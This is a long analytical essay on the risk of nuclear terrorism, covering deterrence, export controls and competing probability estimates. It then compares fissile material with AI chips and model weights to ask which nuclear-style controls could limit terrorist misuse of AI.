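### Theft, collapse and rogue officials

The threat of retaliation influences leaders who make deliberate decisions and can control their own weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts that a deliberate transfer is very unlikely and says the statistics merely confirm something fairly obvious. It objects that theft of material is more likely, and that the study it discusses did not set out to measure that risk. Leah similarly notes that the study assumes the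 source is a state, not an individual like Khan.

Lieber and Press did consider officials acting on their own. A reader suggested to Press that a government might escape punishment for an attack by blaming a semi-independent part of its security forces. The reader noted that the United States had punished Pakistan only lightly, although some part of the Pakistani state had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden. Press replied that if an adviser urged Iran's supreme leader to give two bombs to Hezbollah and then tell the Americans and Israelis that a rogue commander had stolen them, the leader would hang the adviser.

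This argument applies to a leader who pretends to have a rogue commander, but not to a real rogue commander. A commander who expects to die, or whose government is already falling, has little reason to fear retaliation against his country. Press accepted that such a man could get a bomb if a regime collapsed, but said that this was a different danger from the one he and Lieber had studied. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* gives more space to such dangers, with chapters on North Korea as a failed state with nuclear weapons and on Pakistan as "the most dangerous country". It tries to combine the threat of punishment with measures that deny terrorists access.

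Governments could also try to deter negligence. Graham Allison has asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they knew that others would hold them responsible even for stolen ones. They probably would, up to a point. But a leader who discovered a theft would then have a strong reason to hide it, just when a warning could help other countries find the weapon.

### How much credit the controls deserve

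Predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons to states were too pessimistic. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary had named eight that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built it, and South Africa later gave it up. The forecasters generally assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so.

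Robichaud's article in Asterisk attributes the better outcome to several causes that reinforced each other. The superpowers protected allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, exporters restricted what they sold, and countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. He thinks a growing norm against having nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone was weak at first. He calls it "more signal than barrier", and several governments with active weapons programmes stayed outside it.

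R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former science adviser at the US State Department, thinks that technology controls have done little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could now develop a basic centrifuge, a design from the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Tools that were state of the art in the 1950s are now ordinary, and a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect.

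Most of the countries in Kemp's history never built a bomb, so something other than inability must have stopped them. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he suggests that many were content with being able to build one, and preferred good relations with the United States and others to owning a weapon. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want nuclear weapons and into making leaders ashamed to seek them. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely favourable response, accepts that the controls do not stop everything, but doubts that one article will settle a debate that has divided American specialists since 1945.

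Defenders of export controls point to the countries that tried to build the bomb. Albright wrote that few of them could manage without outside help, and Carnegie (2010) made the same point when introducing a discussion between him and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. By Kroenig's count, states transferred enrichment, reprocessing or weapon-design technology to other states at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002. Acton thinks trade rules still matter because enrichment on a useful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen plans.

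These cases suggest where controls have most effect, though they do not refute Kemp, because a country that bought help might still have managed without it. Kemp says that a government must know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technical barriers can worsen such weaknesses. Sweden could have done without foreign centrifuges and chose not to build a bomb, whereas Libya wanted at least the option of one and depended on what it could buy. Controls can therefore be nearly useless against capable countries and still obstruct several of the governments that cause the most worry.

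Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), gives supply restrictions more credit than Kemp does. She argues that when many exporters compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and obtain technology with fewer conditions. The great powers can prevent this only when their rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974 (roughly one every four years), two from 1975 to 1990 (one every eight years) and one from 1991 to 2014 (one in twenty-four years).

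The decline fits her theory, but also several others. Countries with the strongest science and the greatest fear of their enemies may have got the bomb first. Gheorghe does not examine why governments want nuclear weapons, so her figures can't show whether the technology became harder to get or fewer governments wanted it. Her forecast is a better test of the theory. She expects nuclear weapons to spread faster as the world divides into several rival great powers, because those powers will find it harder to restrain their exporters.

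Governments that support export controls are not always as cautious about their own inventions. In 2012 the American nuclear regulator licensed a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might be easier to hide than centrifuges. Acton found that neither the regulator nor the rest of the executive branch had assessed whether the plant would help the technology spread. The company's own assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

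The argument between Kemp and his critics is about states and has little direct bearing on terrorists. A technology that nearly every state could master may still be far beyond a group with no factories and no safe territory. If Kemp is right, however, more governments could acquire HEU, and guarding it would then matter more than licensing exports.

The early 1990s came closest to testing whether guards alone were preventing nuclear terrorism. Security in the former Soviet Union was at its weakest, and thieves sometimes stole kilograms of weapons-usable material. Al-Qaeda was looking for uranium at the time, yet no terrorist bomb followed, so guards can't have been the only obstacle.

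## Estimates of the probability of a terrorist nuclear attack

Several analysts have estimated the chance that a terrorist group will get past all the obstacles to a bomb. Downes and Hobbs found in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017) that published estimates range from one in three billion to more than one in two.

Graham Allison gave the high estimate, writing in 2004 that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was "more likely than not". In 1995 he had seen every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before 2000 unless governments made a determined effort to prevent it. John Mueller, an American political scientist and the best-known sceptic, quotes both warnings in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Neither attack happened, but Allison can reply that his warnings were conditional and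 that governments went on to spend billions on nuclear security, which also makes the warnings almost impossible to test.

Mueller supplied the low figure and Allison the high one. Downes and Hobbs call both figures annual probabilities, which exaggerates the gap between them. Allison's figure covers ten years, and a 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year. Mueller's method estimates the chance that a single plot succeeds, regardless of how many plots there are in a year.

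### Twenty hurdles in a row

Mueller lists about twenty hurdles for a group that wants to build its own bomb. The group has to corrupt insiders who won't change their minds, find brokers who won't cheat, and get the fissile material out of the country, perhaps with the police in pursuit. It has to recruit a team of technicians without making their families suspicious, and keep the work secret for months. Then it has to smuggle a device that may weigh a ton to reliable helpers in the target country.

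If the group has an even chance at each of twenty hurdles, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of clearing them all is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1 million

With a one-in-three chance at each, it is

(1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.5 billion

Mueller's result depends heavily on how many steps the plot is divided into. With ten steps instead of twenty, each still at even odds, the chance becomes 1 in 1,024 for the same plot. Anyone who makes a longer list should give each step better odds, which is easy to forget. Mueller's defenders can say that even odds are generous for some of these steps, since all the known thefts of highly enriched uranium add up to less than 16 pounds (about 7 kg) by the count in his chapter.

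The steps are not independent either. The right figure for each step is the chance of success given that everything before it went well, and a group that has already stolen enough material for a bomb without being noticed is probably unusually capable. Imagine that one group in a hundred has a 90% chance at every hurdle and the rest have slightly under 50%. The average is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group clears all twenty is now

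0.01 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1 in 800

and almost all of it comes from the one good group. Links between steps can also work against a plot. Recruiting more specialists, for example, makes the bomb easier to build and the secret harder to keep.

Second chances matter here as much as they do in building the bomb. Not every hurdle allows one, because a bungled theft brings the police, but if ten of the twenty allow three independent tries each, the chance rises from one in a million to about 1 in 3,900. Substitute routes have a similar effect, since a group that can't bribe a guard may find a seller, and a smuggler can avoid a border post that has a radiation detector. With two independent ways past every hurdle, each with even odds, the chance would be

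0.75²⁰ ≈ 1 in 300

Repeating the whole plot helps much less. A hundred attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one success.

So neither one in a million nor one in 3.5 billion is a measurement. Mueller's weaker claim, that a long series of tasks fails more often than one would guess from any single task, is still sound. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2017 restatement of his view, gives no figure and calls the likelihood that terrorists will acquire a nuclear capacity "vanishingly low".

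Michael Levi used the same chain for a different purpose in his book *On Nuclear Terrorism*. He argued that a plot must succeed at every stage, while defenders need only one failure. He therefore looked at the defences together, as a layered system, and did not try to give each step its own odds. On this view even mediocre defences are worth having. If a plot has to get past ten measures, each with only a 10% chance of stopping it, its chance of getting past them all is

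0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Ten measures that each fail nine times out of ten would together stop about two plots in three.

Levi's argument is about a single plot, in which attackers must succeed at every stage and defenders need to stop only one. The common saying that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once is about a long series of plots. Both are true, but Levi's fits nuclear terrorism better because known attempts are so rare. It assumes, though, that a failure ends the plot. An arrest may do that, but a failed purchase usually doesn't. Al-Qaeda, for example, kept looking after swindlers cheated its buyers.

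### Bunn's model of acquisition attempts

Matthew Bunn's estimate starts with the number of groups and how often they try. Some earlier models gave every site with weapons-usable material a fixed chance of theft, so the risk rose in step with the number of sites. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed instead that a few groups make a few attempts. In his example there are two capable groups, and each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

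| Route | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black-market purchase | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or enough material. Bunn then gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

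0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6% per attempt

At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack somewhere in the world is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4% a year

or about 29% over ten years. Bunn called his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own.

The yearly probability of an attack is almost proportional to each of four quantities: the number of attempts, the chance of acquisition, the chance of building a working bomb and the chance of delivering it. Bunn shows that halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of building a working bomb lowers the ten-year probability to 8%.

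Insider theft accounts for nearly half of the total probability of acquisition. State transfer contributes little, since the ten-year risk would fall only from 29% to 28% if no state ever helped. Bunn was writing three years after the invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration had justified partly by the danger that a hostile state would arm terrorists. He thought guarding material better was a more promising policy. If better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut that of black-market purchases by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall to 14%.

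The evidence for the inputs is uneven. Bunn counted three to six known acquisition attempts in the previous fifteen years, or 10% to 20% a year for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With known attempts only, his ten-year figure would be between 11% and 21%. The 20% chance of success on the black market is not based on any successful purchase. Bunn conceded that it might seem too high, but thought that portable devices for identifying HEU and plutonium would make buyers harder to cheat. The 40% chance of building a bomb is a judgement about know-how, on which specialists still disagree.

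A sceptic can get a very different answer from the same model without assuming anything extreme. Let the chance of acquisition be 2%, the chance of building a bomb 10% and the number of attempts 0.2 a year, and leave delivery at 70%. Over ten years the risk is then

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.2 × 10 ≈ 0.3%

This is about a hundredth of Bunn's figure, though none of the inputs has changed by more than a factor of ten. The public record doesn't clearly rule out either set of inputs.

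Downes and Hobbs think numerical estimates of this kind are misleading. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with too little relevant data for even an excellent analyst to give it a meaningful probability. They also object to the structure of such models, which resemble the event trees engineers use to study nuclear reactors. Terrorists, unlike reactor parts, change their plans when defences improve. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations. Bunn's model also requires the analyst to enter how likely a group is to choose the black market, which the analyst could know only by already understanding the group's strategy. Bunn recognised that terrorists adapt, but in his model their behaviour changes only when the analyst changes the inputs.

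These are good reasons not to take the 29% literally. But a government deciding how much to spend on guards has to make some assumption about the risk, even if it never writes one down. Bunn put the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. If a plot had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss from it would be $4 million, which would justify little spending on security. Downes and Hobbs still see some value in models like Bunn's, because analysts can use them to find exactly where they disagree and what to study next.

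### Asking the experts

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). The 79 who answered this question gave an average of 29.2% and a median of 20%. One put the risk at zero and four put it at 100%. For an attack within five years, the average was 16.4% and the median 10%.

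Bunn remarked that his 29% estimate matched the survey's average by chance. The match does not confirm his model, because Lugar's question also covered attacks by governments. In a separate question, 79% of respondents said that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack. This figure does not measure terrorists' share of the risk, because respondents gave the same answer whether they thought terrorists were slightly more likely to attack or were the only danger.

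Lugar warned that this was not a scientific poll. He had chosen people whose opinions he valued, left out officials serving in the administration, and made some effort to include both the political right and left. The respondents included Allison and Sam Nunn, Lugar's partner in the programme to secure Soviet weapons. Many of them presumably knew each other's work, so the 85 answers are not independent.

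Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They call it pioneering but flawed, and found that most later documents citing it had ignored Lugar's warning. They object that its charts put every answer above zero and below 10% into a single group, so readers can't distinguish a moderate sceptic's 5% from an estimate like Mueller's of one in a million. They also advise anyone running a similar survey to record the experts' reasoning. Lugar's report doesn't explain why one person answered zero and four answered 100%.

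The survey also asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons, and those forecasts can now be checked. The median respondent expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. At most one has joined since, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Of the 63 people who gave a twenty-year forecast, only three expected fewer than two. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that the same people overestimated the risk of nuclear terrorism.

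The forecasts of attacks are harder to score. In a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about nuclear policy, a writer who admitted to being bad at statistics suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year if the five-year estimates were to hold up. But someone who puts the chance of an attack at 10% expects no attack nine times out of ten. Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack in the survey (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological) had occurred since 2005. If the median ten-year estimates were right and the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade with none would have been

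0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 33%

An outcome with a one-in-three chance is no great embarrassment to the forecasters.

### What 81 years without an attack can show

The simplest way to learn from the record is to assume that the chance of an attack has been the same in every year since 1945 and that the years are independent. One can then ask how high the yearly chance could have been without making 81 quiet years very surprising. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper bound when an event has never happened:

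3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7% a year

If the true rate had been 3.7% a year, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks. This rate is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the risk, because a rate of zero would fit the record even better. A rate of 3.7% a year comes to about 31% over ten years, so Bunn's estimate of 29% is just within the bound, even when the bound is based on the whole nuclear age.

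Bunn published his figure in 2006, and two decades have passed since then. If he was right, the chance of no attack in that time was

0.71² ≈ 50%

The chance of no terrorist nuclear attack since 2006 was close to 100% if Mueller was right, and about 50% if Bunn was right. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller by about two to one. Someone who found the two equally credible in 2006 should now give Bunn's figure about a one in three chance of being right, so the record is far from refuting it.

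Zero events do count heavily against the highest estimates. Arms Control Wonk (2007) discussed a figure of 20% a year from the physicist Richard Garwin. At that rate, the chance of nineteen years without an attack would be

0.8¹⁹ ≈ 1.4%

All this depends on treating the yearly rate as constant, which is a strong assumption. Bunn thinks there is a reasonably strong case that no terrorist group was both interested and capable until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to take shape. If so, the first four decades were quiet because nobody was trying, and they say nothing about how a capable group would fare. Starting the count in 1988 leaves 38 years, and the upper bound rises to

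3 ÷ 38 ≈ 7.9% a year

Over a decade that is more than 50%, which is high enough to accommodate even Allison.

The risk has probably changed since 1988 as well. Security in the former Soviet Union was poor in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda had its Afghan base until 2001. If nearly all the danger fell within some ten-year period, the same test would not rule out a yearly chance of about 26% during that period, even if the average over all 81 years was low.

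Counting attempts makes more sense than counting years, because a year without an attempt can't produce a success. By Bunn's count, terrorists had made at most six known attempts in the fifteen years before he wrote, and all failed. Even with his 5.6% chance of success per attempt, six failures in a row would happen about 71% of the time.

Another method does without a constant rate. Nelson and Nelson (2011), in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons*, applied a technique devised by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott to the yearly chance that somebody makes such an attempt. Security analysts often set that chance to 100%, which is good enough for comparing defences at one site but not for dividing a budget between sites that face different threats. Gott's technique assumes only that the present is not a special moment in the life of whatever one is observing. If a quiet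 period has lasted *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

t ÷ (T + t)

The chance of a terrorist nuclear attack in the next ten years would be 10 ÷ 91, or about 11%, if we count from 1945, and 10 ÷ 48, or about 21%, if we count from 1988. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date and does not account for how well governments secure their nuclear material.

A model with separate inputs at least lets analysts estimate how a change in conditions would affect the risk. If every group with enough material could build a working bomb, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to about 60% in Bunn's example, and from 0.3% to nearly 3% in the sceptic's version.

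## Which nuclear barriers have a counterpart in AI

In Bunn's model, a terrorist group's skill at building bombs matters only once it has fissile material. Someone who wants to misuse AI similarly needs access to a model. They can use one that a company runs on its own computers, where the company can watch them and cut them off, or they can obtain the weights and run the model themselves on chips they own or rent. Chips and weights are therefore the closest things AI has to highly enriched uranium and plutonium, though they differ from each other as much as they do from nuclear material.

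### Fissile material, chips and weights

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft leave the owner short? | Yes, though measurement errors can hide a small loss | Yes | No, the owner still has the original |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, at once in a bomb and slowly in a reactor | No, but a chip can do only so much work at a time | No |
| Does it give off a detectable signal? | Yes, though HEU is only weakly radioactive | Not in transit, but a large cluster draws a lot of power | No |
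| Does making it take a large, visible plant? | Usually, though a centrifuge plant can be hard to find | Yes, and very few companies have one | Yes to train a leading model, no to copy it |
| Can the owner get it back? | Yes, if the police find it | Yes, if somebody finds it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer | Not once other people have copies |
| How much skill does using it take? | A great deal, because somebody has to build the bomb | A great deal to train a leading model, much less to run one | Some to set the model up, little to ask it questions |

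Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an AI company can't discover a theft by checking an inventory. It has to detect the copying itself, for instance by spotting unusual traffic on its network. Nuclear operators missed most of the known thefts even though they had inventories to check.

Copying also makes a single theft more serious, because the thief can publish the weights. Suppose that twenty organisations hold equally dangerous weights and that each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. The chance of at least one loss is

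1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The figures are invented, and the calculation would give the same result for twenty plutonium stores with the same odds. But a single loss of weights could make them available to everyone, not just to the one group that a loss of plutonium would supply.

The entry for skill under model weights is the least certain in the table, because asking a model questions is easy but carrying out what it suggests may take as much practice as ever.

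### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for the parallel between uranium and AI chips. Enrichment plants turn mined uranium into material that is below or above the level a weapon needs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and measurable, so outsiders have a chance to monitor them.

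Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not an exact match for uranium. A chip processes data much as a centrifuge processes uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. The difference matters for terrorism because a group that has stolen HEU doesn't need a centrifuge, while a group that has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

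"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why governments could control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy demands for power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies make them. When the paper was published in 2024, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors. By comparison, each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. A buyer of advanced chips therefore has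 hardly any of the choice of suppliers that A.Q. Khan relied on.

Finished models do much worse on the same criteria. Sastry and colleagues rate them low for detectability and ease of measurement, and medium for excludability, presumably because a developer can keep weights private until somebody steals or publishes them. These ratings are judgements, not experimental results.

They also state two limits of the comparison. The first is that chips are not radioactive. A border detector can pick up some nuclear material, and inspectors rely on the link between radiation and the properties of uranium and plutonium, but a crate of chips emits nothing that would reveal it. The second limit concerns satellites. They can find most large data centres, but an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a photograph of the building does not show which models are running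 inside.

The other limit is more damaging. Releasing model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Weapon designs can also leak and spread freely, but a design has often not been enough even for a government. Anyone with moderate skill in machine learning who downloads the weights of a powerful model has skipped the training, which is the step that needed the enormous cluster. Sastry and colleagues put the need for running a single copy at perhaps a few dozen chips. If we take forty as an example and compare it with a cluster of 20,000, the size of one that Amazon had recently announced, then running the model takes

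40 ÷ 20,000 = 1/500

of the hardware. Export controls that reliably stop a smuggler from collecting 20,000 chips may well miss forty, and a group could also rent them.

Sastry and colleagues find it encouraging that nuclear terrorism has never happened, and think the political and technical controls on nuclear technology are probably part of the reason. They may be right, but most of the controls they want to imitate, such as inspections, serial numbers and records of who has what, mainly restrain governments rather than thieves. The comparison therefore supports monitoring the companies and governments that train leading models more than it supports expecting chip controls to keep a finished model away from terrorists.

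### The critics and their answers

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the idea because AI and nuclear technology are so different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the same case in more detail.

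One objection to the comparison is that AI has too many uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear programmes have a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work, which AI lacks. For example, a system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a poison.

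They overstate how clear the nuclear line is when they say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium have no peaceful purpose. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and most separated plutonium is outside weapons programmes. Governments have managed this overlap between civilian and military use for decades by inspecting some of the material and guarding all of it. But any restriction on AI would inconvenience far more people, because separated plutonium has a handful of customers, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release.

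Critics also point out that private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Private ownership removes a protection that nuclear weapons have. A terrorist bomb would require a state's help, negligence or collapse, as the National Academies committee concluded, whereas terrorists can get a capable AI model if a company decides to publish it for commercial reasons. Private ownership does not by itself mean that controls must fail, since export laws have always applied to companies, and the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

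The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other governments treat that country. According to AI Frontiers, the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. For a terrorist group, there could still be a sharp threshold if a model became just good enough to help its members complete a step at which they had always failed. Nobody would know that threshold in advance, and it would differ between groups.

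The IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235 has the advantage of resting on physics, which doesn't change. A rule for AI might instead apply to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, an example that Sastry and colleagues give. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year (an invented rate), then a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take, five years later,

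10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

and would fall far below the limit without being any less dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year. A regulator could lower the limit each time, but would then have to supervise more and more developers.

AI Frontiers goes further and denies that AI has any input comparable to HEU or plutonium. It argues that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the need for them. These are good arguments about China, which can afford to build factories, but a terrorist group can no more build an advanced chip factory than an enrichment plant. Open releases weaken chip controls against terrorists, who don't need to train a model if somebody else releases a good enough one. Klyman and Piliero take nearly this position.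 They think governments can influence who builds the most advanced models, but that very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release.

The critics prefer models from other fields. AI Frontiers recommends the approach of bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements on behaviour, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such agreements can work between governments that want to avoid an accident, but a group planning mass murder would not sign one and would ignore safety standards.

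### A comparison that is useful even when it fails

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works cover the early years of nuclear technology, international strategy, treaties and agencies, and safety rules within one country. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list between nuclear technology and AI, but thinks the critics overlook the purpose of many of these works. An author can compare two technologies without proposing to copy a policy from one to the other.

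She says nuclear history is useful partly for its vocabulary. Some strategists have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country dares to seize dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. Nuclear history also contains warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and an AI treaty that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same response. Still, it is easier to discuss equally bold ideas for AI because serious people once proposed something so radical.

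Hatz thinks researchers can learn even from discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The many objections to an "IAEA for AI", for example, have led them towards controlling hardware, because inspectors can check chips more easily than software. She also reports a reply by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder to check than compliance with some nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

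Her argument is sensible, but the review is weak evidence for it. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written one. Nobody has yet tried most of the proposals, so the fact that 43 works favour learning from nuclear history can't show that the lessons are right. Most of the works also concern rival governments or the regulation of companies, and contain little about terrorists.

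A common objection in this literature is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and that governments will not agree on the danger without one. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support this, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had the bomb. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, draws on the same period to warn that uncontrolled competition over AI will speed up the spread of unsafe technology.

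Two of the works that Hatz reviews deal with secrecy. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about research that could lead to a bomb, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got through the Manhattan Project's security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI laboratory with equally good security would lose its key ideas to rivals at about the same rate.

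### If bombs had been easy to make

Szilard is also the main character in a thought experiment from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make an atomic bomb.

Szilard realises that he must keep this secret, but few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, thousands of expelled students and professors will wonder what the government is hiding, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. The government could try banning the materials instead, but no society can do without metal, and fragments of glass would lie around for years. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just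 curious would destroy many cities. Civilisation then breaks down or, in Bostrom's more optimistic version, constant surveillance and executions on the spot keep some kind of order.

Nearly every barrier between terrorists and a bomb has disappeared in this story. The materials are everywhere and the work needs no skill. Border checks have nothing to look for, and the threat of retaliation means little to someone who expects to die. Only the rarity of the wish to do it remains. Suppose that one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city. In a world of eight billion people that would be

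8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 people

This rate is hypothetical, but not absurd. Only Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda are known to have seriously tried to get nuclear weapons, but the difficulty has probably deterred others, so the number of known attempts is a poor guide to how many groups want them.

Bostrom uses the story to define a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people willing to ruin civilisation would very probably do so, unless governments became far better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more damage. He defines ruin as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether any such technology can be invented, but thinks it unreasonable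 to be confident that none can. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and worries that relying too much on governance could do harm.

*Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the open release of powerful language models to this thought experiment. Weights resemble the battery and glass in being cheap to obtain and impossible to take back. But a model can do physical damage only through people or machines that act on its output. Even with perfect advice, a would-be bomb-maker would still need HEU or plutonium. The thought experiment fits best where knowledge is the only scarce thing an attack needs, as in some attacks on computer systems. Biological attacks fall in between. Bostrom suggests having a few closely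 monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people could not simply buy the machines. This would create a physical bottleneck where none exists yet.

### Information that is "born secret"

The United States has a law that addresses the problem Bostrom's Szilard faces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the government's reading of the Act, as the lawyer James Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), nuclear information is classified without any such decision, even if it is a weapon design that a student worked out alone in a library.

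The government tested this reading in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that putting certain ideas together for the first time was dangerous, even if some of the facts were already public. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction.

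The district judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979) rests on comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it to publish might result in nuclear war. He accepted that it takes skill to recognise which public facts matter and to combine them, and he found ideas in the article that he could not find in print elsewhere.

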